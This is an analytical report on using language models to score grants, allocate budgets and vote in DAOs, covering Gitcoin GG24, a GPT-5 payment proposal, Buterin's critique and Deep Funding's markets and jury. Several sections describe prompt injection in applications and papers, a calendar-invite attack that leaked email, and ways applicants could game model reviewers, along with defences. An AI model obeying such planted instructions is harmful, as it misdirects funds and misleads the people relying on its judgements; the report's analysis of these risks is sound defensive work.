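Gitcoin used a language model cautiously in GG24's Solutions Development Grants, which funded Ethereum projects serving the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. *GG24 Solutions Development Grants Retrospective* (LuukDAO, 2025) reports that 51 projects sent short pre-applications, 22 submitted full proposals, and 19 won grants worth up to $155,000 in total.

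Human reviewers first scored each full proposal from 0 to 10, based on its fit with the SDGs, scalability, innovation, sustainability, and use of open-source code and blockchains. A model then scored it on the same criteria to check that the human reviews were neutral. For the approved projects, the two scores never differed by more than a point, which LuukDAO took as a sign that the human reviewers were accurate. The retrospective mentions no grant decision that changed because of the model's score.

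The human scores for the 19 projects ranged from 4 to 8.5. A reviewer who gave every project 6.5 would have been within a point on only 12 of them, so the model did more than give middling scores. Its agreement with the human scores would mean little if it had seen them, and LuukDAO doesn't say whether it had, which model it was or what scores it gave. Agreement is also weak evidence of neutrality, because people and models may both be biased toward well-written proposals. A one-point difference could also affect funding, since three projects that scored 7.3 were in line for $12,500 each and one that scored 8.3 was in line for $20,000.

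Fit with the SDGs was a purpose rule, but it worked as a score instead of a ban. If the reviewers weighted the five criteria equally, a project with 0 for fit and 9 for everything else would have averaged 7.2, a respectable score for this round. The pre-application stage probably removed projects that fit so poorly, but a mildly harmful one could still have made up the lost points by scoring well on innovation.

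### A proposal to let GPT-5 set the payments

In September 2025 a developer asked Gitcoin to fund software that would give a model much more power. In Porton's proposal, *Citizen Grants GCP*, people would register and link their profiles on sites such as GitHub instead of applying for grants. GPT-5 would search the web for each person's work and decide what share of the world's income they deserved. Every week the program would divide its treasury in proportion to those shares and pay from an ordinary Ethereum account, with no smart contract to limit it.

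If grants are divided in proportion to the value a model assigns each person, one inflated value can greatly reduce everyone else's share. When the model values 100 people equally, each gets 1% of the money. If one of them gets the model to multiply their value by 100, they receive 100/199 of the money, or about half.

Porton expected such attempts and listed defences. The program would reword its question at random, ask it several times, discard extreme answers and average the rest. It would ban people who planted instructions, and a person would check the 100 highest earners. He preferred to lower the payment of people who merely praised themselves too much rather than ban them, because an enemy could post the praise to get someone else banned. His ban on planted instructions has the same problem, since an enemy could plant them, for instance in a comment on someone's code.

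Another forum member asked for public explanations, a trial in which people double-checked every payment, and a permanent way to appeal to the community. Porton had meant to automate appeals eventually but accepted all three requests. He also cited a ChatGPT answer that laid out a plan for his own mathematical research to receive $1 billion a year. He thought this might reflect the research's importance, but ChatGPT might also have overrated the work because he was the one asking.

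He requested 4,000 USDC to build the software. Participants told him to find someone running part of GG24 who wanted to use it. The thread records no approval and no payments to him or by the model.

### Buterin's objection

Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, argued against the whole approach on 13 September 2025. He was responding to a demonstration by Eito Miyamura, the founder of a security company, in which hidden instructions in a calendar invitation made ChatGPT leak a user's private email. According to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto*, Buterin wrote that this was also why "naive 'AI governance' is a bad idea". He expected that if a model allocated funding, people would plant demands for money "in as many places as they can", along with a jailbreak, which is text that gets a model to abandon its rules.

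Buterin added that an applicant can profit from the model without taking it over. AMBCrypto's *Why 'info finance' is the future, not 'AI governance,' per Vitalik Buterin* quotes him on "lower-grade goodharting", which he compared to a fraudster wearing a suit to look trustworthy. The term comes from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. An applicant who learns that a model scores long lists of milestones highly can supply one without planning to meet them. A filter for malicious instructions wouldn't catch this, because the application contains none.

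Some replies disputed the first point. Sreeram Kannan, founder of the crypto project EigenLayer, thought developers would solve the problem of jailbreaks fairly quickly. Another user suggested using smart contracts to limit what the AI may do. A contract could stop one applicant from taking half the treasury, but it couldn't verify that the model had ranked the applicants on merit.

### Planted instructions in tests

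The closest experiments come from scientific publishing, where some authors have hidden instructions in their papers for any model that reviews them. Researchers disagree about how well this works. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), planting an instruction in 1,441 papers raised their average rating by about 0.35, to 7.21, and barely changed the topics the reviews covered. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested many models on papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference and called very simple instructions "highly effective", reporting acceptance rates of up to 100%.

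The two results may differ less than they appear to. Keuper also found that many models accepted more than 95% of papers, which leaves little room for an attack to raise the acceptance rate. An average can also hide large effects. The average rise would be 0.35 if one paper in ten gained 3.5 points and the others gained nothing.

Even a small rise in score may be enough to win a grant, because applicants compete for a fixed sum and models tend to give them similar scores. In one set of UK applications described below, a model's scores had a standard deviation of only 0.31 on a six-point scale. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, an extra 0.2 points would move an average application past about a quarter of the others.

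Kannan's prediction has come partly true, though McCauley and colleagues' benchmark showed that newer models follow their rules unevenly. Conditions in a grant programme also favour a determined attacker. If the reviewer is a public model, an applicant can privately test hundreds of drafts on it and submit only the one that scores best, so the programme never sees the other attempts.

The same rehearsal would work for milder gaming, which researchers have tested less. Thorne and colleagues came closest to testing it when they planted flaws in six proposals to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a UK funder. The flaws included unrealistic timelines, unclear writing and a poor fit with the funding call. The models readily spotted proposals that didn't fit the call but missed most of the flaws in clarity. Human evaluators found the models' comments largely valid but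 too focused on compliance. This suggests that an applicant could do well by addressing every item in the guidelines, even if the plan doesn't make sense as a whole. But the experiment used only six proposals, and nobody rewrote one to get a better review from the model.

### How closely models match expert reviewers

A model that is hard to manipulate may still judge applications poorly. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test on recent grants. Six models scored 2,267 applications to EPSRC and its social science counterpart, the ESRC, all from 2023. To keep the applications confidential, the team used small and medium-sized models that could run on a secure machine. The models were given only two sections of each application.

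Every model gave higher average scores than the human reviewers, and nearly all the models' scores varied less. In the second EPSRC call, reviewers averaged 4.34 out of 6 with a standard deviation of 0.87. The best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, averaged 4.73 with a standard deviation of 0.31. Thelwall and colleagues therefore compared rankings instead of scores, using a correlation that is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

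| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Gemma and the reviewers' average score | 0.26 |
| Gemma and a single reviewer | 0.19 |
| One reviewer and another | 0.24 |
| Gemma and a single panel member | 0.14 |
| One panel member and another | 0.38 |

These numbers are low for the people as well as the model. Gemma agreed with an individual reviewer almost as much as another reviewer did. It did much worse against the panels that made the final choices. But panel members had read the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, so shared information explains part of their agreement.

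The same study also measured agreement using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, two rankings agree on (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs. Gemma's tau with the reviewers' average was between 0.15 and 0.22, so given two applications, it would pick the one the reviewers preferred between 57% and 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

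An older set of grants gave similar results. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Thelwall and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 142 Swedish medical proposals from 1994. Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.24 with the experts' scores when it read the full text and 0.33 when it read only the title and summary. With so few proposals, the difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that reading the full proposal helps a model judge it better.

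Larger commercial models might do better than these. The bunched scores would still be a problem for a scheme like Porton's, which he said needed no protection against Sybil attacks because it didn't use quadratic funding. If a model rates a nearly empty profile almost as highly as a distinguished one, someone with ten nearly empty profiles collects almost ten times as much as someone with one distinguished profile.

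### Models that divide a budget

When a model scores applications one at a time, someone else must work out which ones the budget can cover. Researchers have also asked models to choose a whole set of projects, using data from participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget.

In *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, Damle and Faltings (2025) gave three openly available models 24 such problems. Each had 10 or 20 projects, about 75 voters recruited online, and a budget of $400,000 or $500,000. The models had to maximise the total number of votes for the funded projects without overspending. For comparison, a simple program went through the projects from most to fewest votes per dollar and funded each one that still fitted the budget.

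The models' choices achieved on average about two-thirds of the program's total. In 20% to 28% of cases, depending on how the researchers presented the votes, the answer exceeded the budget or had the wrong format. In one of these, a model chose five projects costing about $816,000, wrote that this was over the $500,000 limit and that it would keep only three, and then listed all five in its answer. In another case, a model stopped after allocating $137,000, while the program allocated $481,400.

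These models date from 2024, and current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes. Checking the budget also doesn't require a language model. Ordinary code can add up costs and reject a list that exceeds the budget, though it can't assess whether a list within the budget is a good one.

In some runs the researchers removed the votes and told the models only the voters' age, sex and education. The models achieved 68% of the program's total without the votes and 67% with them. Damle and Faltings see promise in this for cases where votes are hard to collect. Another explanation is that the models made poor use of the votes, since the votes contained all the information needed to match the program.

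*LLM Voting* (2024) compared language models with people in a budgeting experiment and found that the models' choices were less diverse and more influenced by cost. The greater weight on cost might be welcome, but a treasury that replaced its voters with copies of one model would lose much of the range of opinion that makes a vote informative.

A language model can also write the rule that turns votes into a budget, instead of reviewing individual projects. Thach, Sha and Chan (2026) tested this approach in *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*. On more than 600 real budgets from four countries, the models' rules generally produced more total benefit than rules written by people and were about as fair. The finished rule uses votes and costs and doesn't read applications, so a sentence planted in an application can't influence it. People still have to vote, though,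 so fake accounts and low turnout are problems again.

### Models that vote on DAO proposals

In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) built an agent on GPT-4o mini and had it vote on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. For each proposal, software collected the text, the forum discussion, the votes so far, similar past proposals and market data, and the model chose one option. Its choice matched the outcome in 92.5% of cases, compared with 76.6% for the average regular voter.

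Most of the votes were easy to predict. The winning option received 94% of the voting power on average. Three-quarters of the proposals were two-option votes on whether to make a change, and the agent got 99% of those right.

| Type of proposal | Number | People matched the outcome | Agent matched the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, calls for a change | 2,553 | 94% | 99% |
| Two options, no change | 398 | 61% | 64% |
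| Several options, calls for a change | 360 | 83% | 89% |
| Several options, no change | 71 | 42% | 36% |

Outside the first row, the agent was right about 72% of the time. On the 156 contested proposals, where the winner had at most 60% of the voting power, it matched the outcome in 54.2% of cases. It matched 58.1% of the 118 contested proposals with two options, which isn't clearly better than chance in a sample that small. The agent's advantage over people also depends on the measure. Weighted by voting power, average agreement was 91.2% for the agent and 90.8% for people.

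The agent could see how each vote was going, so it might have backed whichever side was ahead. Capponi and colleagues tested this by having it vote before there was any discussion or tally, and it still matched 91.7% of outcomes. But some of these old proposals and their results could have been in GPT-4o mini's training data.

An agent that matches a DAO's decisions may still be choosing badly, because those decisions reflect what the largest token holders wanted. An agent that copied them perfectly would also copy any takeover. Capponi and colleagues used the market's reaction as a more independent test. The price of a DAO's token rose after roughly half of the decisions the agent supported, which was similar to the share for decisions the DAOs actually made. They take this as a sign that the agent's choices were economically valid, though it gives little reason to think they were better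 than the DAOs' own. The agent was instructed to maximise the organisation's long-term growth, which is a financial goal, and was given no rule about harm. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model would refuse to fund a profitable but harmful project.

In February 2026, Buterin proposed personal AI agents that would learn from each user's history and vote in DAOs on that user's behalf, according to BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*. Manipulators would have to fool many agents instead of one, but if most agents used the same underlying model, the same proposal text might fool most of them. BeTrueCore, which promotes its own encrypted voting system, agrees that low turnout is a problem but wants people to cast the votes.

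### Several models, hidden criteria and human sign-off

Buterin proposes an open market of models, checked by a human jury, as an alternative to a single model. Deep Funding is based on this idea. Richardson (2025), in *Vitalik Buterin Warns Against 'Naive AI Governance,' Pushes for This Market-Driven Alternative*, quotes him calling this "inherently more robust", partly because the models differ and partly because outsiders have a reason to find and correct faults.

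A programme can get some of that diversity without a market by taking the median score of several models. If a planted instruction works on each of five models 10% of the time, independently, it works on at least three of them, and so controls the median, less than 1% of the time. As with agents that approve payments together, this helps only if the models make different mistakes. Thorne and colleagues gave a model several personas to imitate a panel of experts. This "council" cost far more than one ordinary reading and did no better. Having the model review each section separately worked better.

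Hiding the criteria, or rewording them at random as Porton proposed, makes it harder to tailor an application to one exact prompt. It does little to stop applicants from exploiting biases that most models share, such as giving higher scores to plans that look confident and complete. Applicants can discover these biases by practising on any public model. Secrecy also prevents honest applicants from disputing rules they haven't seen.

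Human sign-off helps most when the person forms an opinion before seeing the model's. Miyamura warned that people who have to confirm many actions end up approving them without thinking, and a reviewer with many applications already scored by a model faces much the same risk. The Solutions Development Grants avoided this by having people score first, but that meant the model saved them no time.

La Caixa, a Spanish foundation, uses a model to flag the weakest research proposals it receives. Two experts then look briefly at each flagged proposal, and La Caixa rejects it at this stage only if both agree that it is weak. All other proposals go on to three detailed reviews. An applicant who fools the model therefore gets only a full review by people, which is worth much less than a grant.

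The best argument for giving models a bigger role is that people do the job badly. UK reviewers barely agreed with one another, and Capponi and colleagues report that turnout in DAO votes often falls well below 10%. Some funders already choose partly by lottery among proposals that pass a quality check. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that a model might replace one of several reviewers, or decide alone where grants are too small to justify an expert's time or where the alternative is random selection. An $800 grant for a mapping library would probably be small enough.

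Human reviewers who disagree make different mistakes, and applicants can't test drafts on them in advance. A single model has the same blind spots for every application in every round. It also can't take responsibility for a bad grant. In *Slaying the Dragon*, Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025) warn that nobody may be accountable for a decision that an AI makes. Thelwall and colleagues argue that for UK grants, responsibility would move from the academics who now review them to the funding councils that chose to use the model.

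## Deep Funding: how models are chosen to set grant weights

Buterin's alternative to a single model grew out of what he called "info finance". In a November 2024 essay, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024), he proposed to "start from a fact that you want to know" and then design a market to elicit it from participants. The familiar example is a prediction market, where people trade claims that pay out according to a later result, so prices serve as forecasts. Anyone who thinks a price is wrong can profit by correcting it, and everyone else can read the forecast for free.

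Prediction markets on small questions tend to fail because no expert will spend a day on analysis to win a few hundred dollars. In Coinlive's translated version of the essay, *From prediction markets to info finance*, Buterin expected AI to change this, because a program can study a question so cheaply that even a market with 10 dollars of trading might give a decent answer. BeInCrypto quotes him on "millions of mini-markets" for decisions that matter little individually, and dividing a grant budget among thousands of pieces of software involves many such decisions.

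Deep Funding, which Buterin launched in December 2024, relies on human jurors to judge only a small sample of what its models have to predict. It needs jurors because no one will ever announce the true value of a piece of software, as officials announce the result that settles an election market. *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) gives the project's slogan as "AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel".

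### Dividing credit

Grant reviewers usually have to decide how much a project is worth, a question that Gitcoin's *Deep Funding (AI-PGF)* (2026) treats as far too broad. The question in Deep Funding is how much of the credit for one piece of software belongs to another that it relies on. For instance, the hypothetical DAO's mapping library might use one package to read map files and another to compress images. Its developer may not know what either package is worth to the world, but can probably tell which matters more to the library.

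The organisers arrange these relationships in a graph with Ethereum at the top. Below it are the seed repositories, the software projects that receive money directly, and below those are their dependencies, the projects whose code they rely on. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights that divide the same credit add up to 1. Each seed repository also has an originality score, the share of its grant that it keeps instead of passing to its dependencies. In *Deep Funding: A Prediction Market For Open Source Dependencies*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta (2025) suggest 0.2 for the Brave browser, which is built on Chromium's code, and 0.8 for the programming language Solidity, whose developers try to rely on little else.

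Gitcoin reports that the organisers released data on about 40,000 dependency links for the pilot. The contest itself was smaller, with 34 seed repositories and more than 5,000 dependencies, which required 15,000 weights, according to Deep Funding's *SCALING HIGH QUALITY HUMAN JUDGEMENT*.

The results can be no better than the graph. Gitcoin warns that the graph leaves out help that isn't code, such as research or teaching, and that projects could add unnecessary dependencies to improve their position. Automatically generated lists also include many packages that a project never uses directly. The starting list for GG24 had 13,099 project-dependency pairs. Niemerg's *Lessons from Building Verdict* (2026) explains how a small language model searched each project's code for signs that it used the package, which left 5,314 pairs. Niemerg says this removed about 79% of the list, but the drop from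 13,099 to 5,314 is 59%.

### The contest

Anyone could submit a set of weights. Jurors compared projects two at a time, which is easier than ranking dozens. For each pair, they chose the project that had been more valuable to Ethereum's success and estimated how many times more valuable it was, from 1 to 1,024. The organisers would then score each submission against the jurors' answers and pay the projects according to the winning weights. In the late 2025 version of the contest, they kept some comparisons private for the final ranking so that contestants couldn't simply fit their weights to the published answers.

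Buterin put up $250,000 for the pilot. Of this, $170,000 was meant for the projects, $40,000 for the models that best matched the jurors, and $40,000 for open-source submissions that the jurors found interesting. The organisers later reduced the $80,000 for contestants to $50,000. According to *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, $30,000 of the $50,000 was for submissions and $20,000 for people who improved the contest's design. Gitcoin had expected results on 27 February 2025, but the deadline for submissions moved to May and then to the end of June. A later contest, open until October, covered 45 repositories instead of 34.

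Before this, the organisers ran a practice contest, evalscience's *DeepFunding Mini-Contest*, in which models predicted how much money projects had received in past funding rounds. The project's page on the grant-tracking site Karma HQ reports 15 good submissions competing for $20,000. Past grants were convenient test data because the amounts were already known. But those amounts partly reflected which projects donors had heard of, so a model that predicted them well also learned the bias Deep Funding was meant to correct.

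A "model" in these contests can be any method of producing weights. One contestant wrote a single script that fitted a strength score to each of the 45 repositories, according to *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, another contestant describes scoring 98 repositories by hand and using a formula to turn the scores into weights, so those weights were based on one person's judgment.

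### The scoring rule

The contestant with the script also describes how the organisers scored submissions in the 2025 contest. Suppose a juror says that project a is m times as valuable as project b, and a submission gives the two projects weights wₐ and w_b. The error on that judgement is

(ln wₐ − ln w_b − ln m)²

where ln is the natural logarithm. The score is the average error over all the judgements, and the lowest score wins. Since ln wₐ − ln w_b equals ln(wₐ/w_b), the formula compares the submission's ratio with the juror's. Taking logarithms means that a ratio twice as large as the juror's costs the same as one half as large.

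Suppose one juror says the DAO's mapping library is twice as valuable as its font project, and another says the font project is three times as valuable as its password tool. Three people submit weights.

| Submission | Library | Font project | Password tool | Error on "twice" | Error on "three times" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 1.21 | 0.84 |
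| Modest differences | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Exact match | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With modest differences, the library's weight is 1.67 times the font project's. The logarithms of 1.67 and 2 are 0.51 and 0.69, so the difference is 0.18 and its square is 0.03. The exact match wins, and the three projects would receive $6,000, $3,000 and $1,000 from a $10,000 budget.

Real jurors contradict one another. If a third juror says the library is only twice as valuable as the password tool, no weights can match all three answers, because the other two imply that it is six times as valuable. The best-scoring weights are then about 0.48, 0.35 and 0.17, which miss all three answers by the same factor.

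Squaring the errors gives extreme answers a lot of influence. If a juror says 1,000 times and a submission implies 10 times, the squared error is about 21, which equals the total for 44 judgements that are each wrong by a factor of two. An alternative, Huber loss, squares small errors but increases the penalty only linearly for large ones. With a threshold of 1, the extreme answer would count as much as 17 of those judgements.

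In 2025 Yeung and colleagues used Huber loss for the prediction market and squared errors for the contest, so the same answers could produce two different sets of "correct" weights. GG24 contestants describe Huber loss as the scoring rule for seed repositories. *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* describes a simpler rule for dependencies, which adds up the differences between the predicted weights and the jury's. David Gasquez, who took part in both the contest and the market, writes that the choice of formula greatly affects what contestants and projects receive. He wants a clearer process for deciding who chooses it, and why.

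Another weakness of the squared-error formula is that it measures only the ratios between projects that jurors compared. Suppose the DAO adds a charting package that no juror compares with anything. A submission could give it a weight of 0.5 and halve the winning weights of the other three projects to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The submission would still get a perfect score because the ratios among those three stay the same. But half the money would now go to the charting package. Someone with an accurate model and a stake in that package could divert the money without hurting their chance of winning.

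They don't know which projects the jurors will compare, which should deter them. If a juror says the charting package and the font project are equally valuable, the submission has an error of 1.45, worse than any in the table. But the deterrent works only if the jurors could plausibly assess any project. The pilot's jury data covered the seed repositories but only 144 of more than 5,000 dependencies. The organisers could also look for strange weights, but with 15,000 to check, they would probably catch only the most blatant.

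### From contest to market

Another weakness of the contest was that a model builder could submit several sets of weights under different names and collect a prize for whichever happened to come closest to the jurors' answers. Yeung and colleagues give this as one reason for moving to a prediction market on a platform called Seer, where the market prices become the grant weights. Profits there depend on how much a trader bets, so dividing $100 among ten accounts earns no more than betting it from one. Traders can also limit their bets to the projects they know about, while contestants had to submit a weight for every project.

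The seed repositories share one market. Each project has a token that eventually pays out, in dollars, the weight the jurors give that project. Anyone can buy a full set, with one token for each project, for a dollar. Because the weights add up to 1, the set always pays back exactly a dollar. A trader can sell the tokens that seem overpriced and keep the rest, or buy single tokens from others. If the mapping library's token costs 5 cents, the market price implies a weight of 5%. A trader who buys 1,000 of these tokens for $50 will receive $80 if the jurors' answers imply a weight of 8%, and $30 if they imply 3%.

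Each seed repository has its own originality market. An "UP" token pays the originality score and a "DOWN" token pays the remainder, so the price of UP is the market's estimate of the score. Because the jurors can't score every project, a trader first spends a dollar on a set of claims, one for each project. If the jurors score ten projects, the claims on those ten are worth 10 cents each and the rest are worth nothing. The trader can split any claim into UP and DOWN tokens. The trader can therefore use the same dollar to bet on every project at once, and bets on projects that the jurors skip neither gain nor lose money.

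The market for dependencies combines the two designs. Each dependency of a seed repository has a token that pays out its share of the credit, but only if the jurors evaluate that repository's dependencies.

Yeung and colleagues compare the traders to students who have to study every topic because any of them might be in the exam. Their mathematics for originality assumes that the organisers choose projects for evaluation at random. But they also propose checking projects whose prices are volatile or where somebody has paid for a check, and traders could predict or even cause either of these. In GG24, the jury's software picked projects at random for the originality questions. When jurors compared seed repositories, it prompted them to start with the three they found most valuable, so traders could guess that famous projects would receive more attention.

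### From weights to payments

*Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* uses go-ethereum, a program for running the Ethereum network, to show how the three markets together divide the round's $350,000 for Deep Funding. If go-ethereum had a weight of 0.1, its share would be $35,000. At an originality score of 80%, it would keep $28,000 and pass on $7,000 to its dependencies. In general, a dependency receives from each seed repository that uses it

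pool × seed repository's weight × (1 − originality) × dependency's share

A package with a 5% share among go-ethereum's dependencies would get $350. If it also had a 10% share among the dependencies of another seed repository, with a weight of 0.04 and an originality score of 50%, it would get another $700. Its developers would receive $1,050 in total without applying for a grant or asking anyone for support. This is how Deep Funding is meant to reach the less visible code that Gitcoin found donors were overlooking.

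An earlier winning model also helped to decide which projects could take part. The organisers kept 44 repositories from a trial run and collected 201 new candidates, from which the model selected 80. The organisers then removed any that had gone three months without a change to the code or that described themselves as apps, which left 53. They also added Deep Funding's own repository, making 98 in total. (One contestant cut its weight by 10% on the grounds that it was contest tooling.)

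The organisers don't list any ethical tests. The jurors' question, about value to Ethereum's success, is a kind of purpose rule, but it doesn't cover harm. As with retroactive funding, a harmful project can at worst receive nothing, because weights can't be negative. If the trawler module were somehow useful to Ethereum's developers, the harm to fish would affect its grant only if jurors chose to consider it and the models or traders predicted that they would.

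The markets also needed opening prices. For the seed repositories, these came from the same winning model. For the dependencies, Niemerg had a language model compare random pairs, about five for every dependency. The model made the strongest case for each package, then chose one and estimated how many times more valuable it was. A program then fitted weights to these answers. Niemerg says this would give reasonable results even if few people traded. In that case, though, one person's AI system would determine where most of the dependency money went, which is close to the arrangement Buterin warned against.

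The organisers also have to provide money for traders to trade against, and the amount affects the final weights. Prices barely move from where they started if there is too much, and swing wildly if there is too little. The organisers acknowledge this problem and want to try other market designs.

### Why a contest should be harder to manipulate

Applicants can't rehearse for Deep Funding as easily as for a single public model, because they don't know which model will win, and many models can trade in the market at the same time. If text in a project's documentation causes one model to overrate the project, that model's predictions will be further from the jurors' answers, so it should do worse in the contest or lose money in the market. Other traders can profit from such errors, so they have a reason to look for them.

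The GG24 organisers apply the same argument to a project that buys its own UP tokens until the price shows 100% originality, hoping to keep its whole grant. If the jurors later decide on 80%, anyone who paid a dollar for an UP token loses 20 cents, and traders who bought DOWN tokens for less than 20 cents make a profit. In quadratic funding, by contrast, a project caught using fake donors mainly risks its reputation.

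This assumes that other traders notice and have enough money to push the price back. It also assumes that trading losses would deter the project, although a larger grant might more than cover them. Gasquez thinks a project could profit by pushing up its own price at the last minute.

The models also have to make different mistakes. Two GG24 contestants say they adjusted the organisers' baseline weights, one by multiplying some projects' weights by hand-picked factors and the other by exaggerating the differences between projects. An error in the baseline could survive in both submissions, and the opening prices might carry the same error into the market.

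A more serious problem is that the jurors may not be independent of the models. When developers assessed their own projects' dependencies for GG24, the software showed them Niemerg's AI-generated weights and let them change the ones they disagreed with. Contestants could download those weights too, so a model could match the jury partly by copying the suggestions the jury had seen. Niemerg's system also drew on text that projects write about themselves, such as their readme files. If a misleading readme skewed its weights, the error could reach the jurors, the opening prices and the contestants' data, and the check meant to expose a manipulated model might reward it.

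Even without manipulation, the models have to predict the jurors' opinions, which may differ from a project's real value. Yeung and colleagues accept that jurors may be biased, but argue that if the organisers keep the jurors' identities secret, traders can't bet on those biases and prices should move towards the true values. This may work for one juror's quirks, but traders can still guess what jurors of a certain kind tend to prefer. The GG24 contestant who scored projects by hand ranked Ethereum's core software above developer tools because he expected a jury of Ethereum insiders to do so.

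Gasquez asks how anyone would know whether Deep Funding had succeeded, since the jurors' answers are the only measure of the right weights. He also asks why the organisers don't skip the market and pay projects directly from the jurors' comparisons, if those comparisons connect all the projects. This seems a fair question for the 98 seed repositories. As few as 97 well-chosen comparisons could connect them all, and the jurors had already made about 200 when the organisers described the round, although contradictory answers would require many more. Jurors can compare only a small fraction of the thousands of dependencies, so models have to supply most of the weights.

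## The human jury behind Deep Funding

Deep Funding's models and traders try to predict jurors' answers, so its grants can be only as good as those answers. In the GG24 round, jurors use a web app called Verdict, which Allan Niemerg built in late 2025. Anyone whose Ethereum account has an ENS name can log in.

### What a juror does

A juror first picks the three seed repositories they consider most valuable. Verdict adds seven more at random, and the juror can swap any of those for another random one. The juror then compares repositories in pairs, each time choosing a winner and the factor by which it wins. On a separate screen, the juror gives originality scores to three random repositories. Jurors can skip a comparison they don't feel qualified to make. The organisers want written reasons, and prefer a few well-explained judgements to many unexplained ones.

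*Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* says each juror makes ten comparisons and three originality judgements, at 2 to 20 minutes per question, for a total of between 26 minutes and more than four hours. At the time of that update, the organisers had about 500 evaluations from 50 people: roughly 200 comparisons of seed repositories, 50 originality judgements and 240 judgements about dependencies.

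If all 50 people had finished, they would have made 500 comparisons of seed repositories, or 10 each. The 200 comparisons therefore fit Niemerg's count of about 20 jurors who completed the process out of about 50 logins. The originality judgements are especially sparse, since 50 judgements can cover at most 50 of the 98 seed repositories.

Dependencies work differently. Maintainers, the people who look after a project's code, correct Niemerg's AI-generated weights instead of comparing pairs.

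### How much the jurors agreed

An earlier trial collected about 650 comparisons from 45 jurors over nine months. Niemerg found that the median juror's answer was that one project was five times as valuable as the other, but the weights that best fitted all the answers implied a median ratio of 1.8. He concludes that jurors exaggerated differences by a factor of about three. Jurors also disagreed about which project was more valuable 40% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random answers.

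Disagreement may explain much of the apparent exaggeration. If two jurors disagree about a pair 40% of the time, the jury is split roughly 72 to 28. Suppose every juror says "five times", but 28% favor the other project. Under the squared-error formula, the best-fitting ratio is 5^(0.72 − 0.28), or about 2. Huber loss with a threshold of 1 would give about 3.4, so disagreement would explain less of the apparent exaggeration.

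Jurors in the trial agreed much more about dependencies. They chose the same winner in 89% of the 28 pairs that exactly two jurors had compared. But the questions may just have been easy, since the lists mixed vital libraries with formatting packages and build tools. Niemerg calls comparing them absurd.

The trial's jurors also couldn't see how their answers would affect the funding. One rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. After the organisers combined this rating with the other answers, Solidity received about a quarter of the money, and nobody knows whether the juror wanted it to get that much.

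### Why so few people finished

Buterin and the Ethereum Foundation reposted the announcement when Verdict launched in December 2025, and many people visited but few stayed. According to Niemerg, most of the data came from people whom Devansh Mehta, the programme's leader, had contacted personally. Almost all the dependency judgements came from sessions in which Mehta sat down with a maintainer or talked them through the app on a call.

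The slow login annoyed people, and some jurors felt they had to know all 98 repositories before they could choose three. Niemerg thinks motivation was a bigger obstacle than either. Traders can make a profit and model builders can win prizes, but jurors get only recognition. The organisers planned to spend $25,000 on a contest to recruit model builders, and the same money could have paid each of the 50 jurors $500.

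Niemerg proposes making jury work a condition of funding, with at least one person from each seed repository required to complete the process. This would produce 980 comparisons and 294 originality judgements, several times as many as the organisers had. He considers the requirement fair because projects would contribute to a system that benefits them, and their developers know their own code best.

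Developers also have the most to gain from a biased answer. Verdict lets jurors choose three repositories, so developers could make sure they compare their own project with its rivals. Jurors who must finish the questions to get paid may also rush and accept whatever the AI suggests. Niemerg doesn't propose a rule to keep developers from judging their own projects.

Paying jurors would avoid some of this. Yeung and colleagues suggest using outside money or confiscated bonds, deposits that people lose if they nominate a project that turns out to have little value. But paying jurors for agreeing with the final result would be risky. Gasquez notes that rating jurors this way biases them towards the average, which would discourage a juror who knows something the others don't.

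### The committee that decides which answers count

A committee reads the judgements and accepts only those with strong reasons. Its three members are Andrew Coathup, Conor Svenson and Mehta, and any two of them can add a new member. The organisers call the arrangement a stopgap, acknowledge that the committee "holds significant power", and ask for advice on its design.

Some filter is necessary when anyone with an ENS name can be a juror, because one person can register many names. But the committee can change the result by choosing which answers to reject. Suppose four jurors say the hypothetical DAO's mapping library is twice as valuable as its font project, and two say the reverse. The best-fitting ratio is 1.26, so the library gets 56% of the money the two projects share. If the committee rejects the two dissenting answers as poorly explained, the ratio rises to 2 and the library gets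 67%.

Mehta is also one of the round's three operators. He recruits most of the jurors, sits with many of the maintainers while they answer, and votes on whether their answers count. Coathup and Svenson come from the Dev Tools Guild. The trial drew some of its repositories from the guild, and 44 of the trial's 45 carried over into GG24, so some of the guild's projects are presumably competing for the money. Nothing suggests that Mehta, Coathup or Svenson has misused the position, but misuse would be hard for an outsider to detect. The judgements stay private until the round ends, so committee members could also bet on them in the market before other traders see them.

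Strong reasons are poor evidence that a juror knows the subject or even wrote the answer, because a language model can argue fluently for either side of almost any comparison. Publishing the rejected judgements alongside the accepted ones would at least let others check whether the committee favoured one side.

### Help that may steer the jury

Verdict shows jurors an AI-written summary of each project, and these summaries were its most popular feature. It also shows a suggestion from a model called Nalla-1 alongside each comparison, with a winner, a factor and a short explanation. Niemerg wanted jurors to have a reference point they could accept or argue with.

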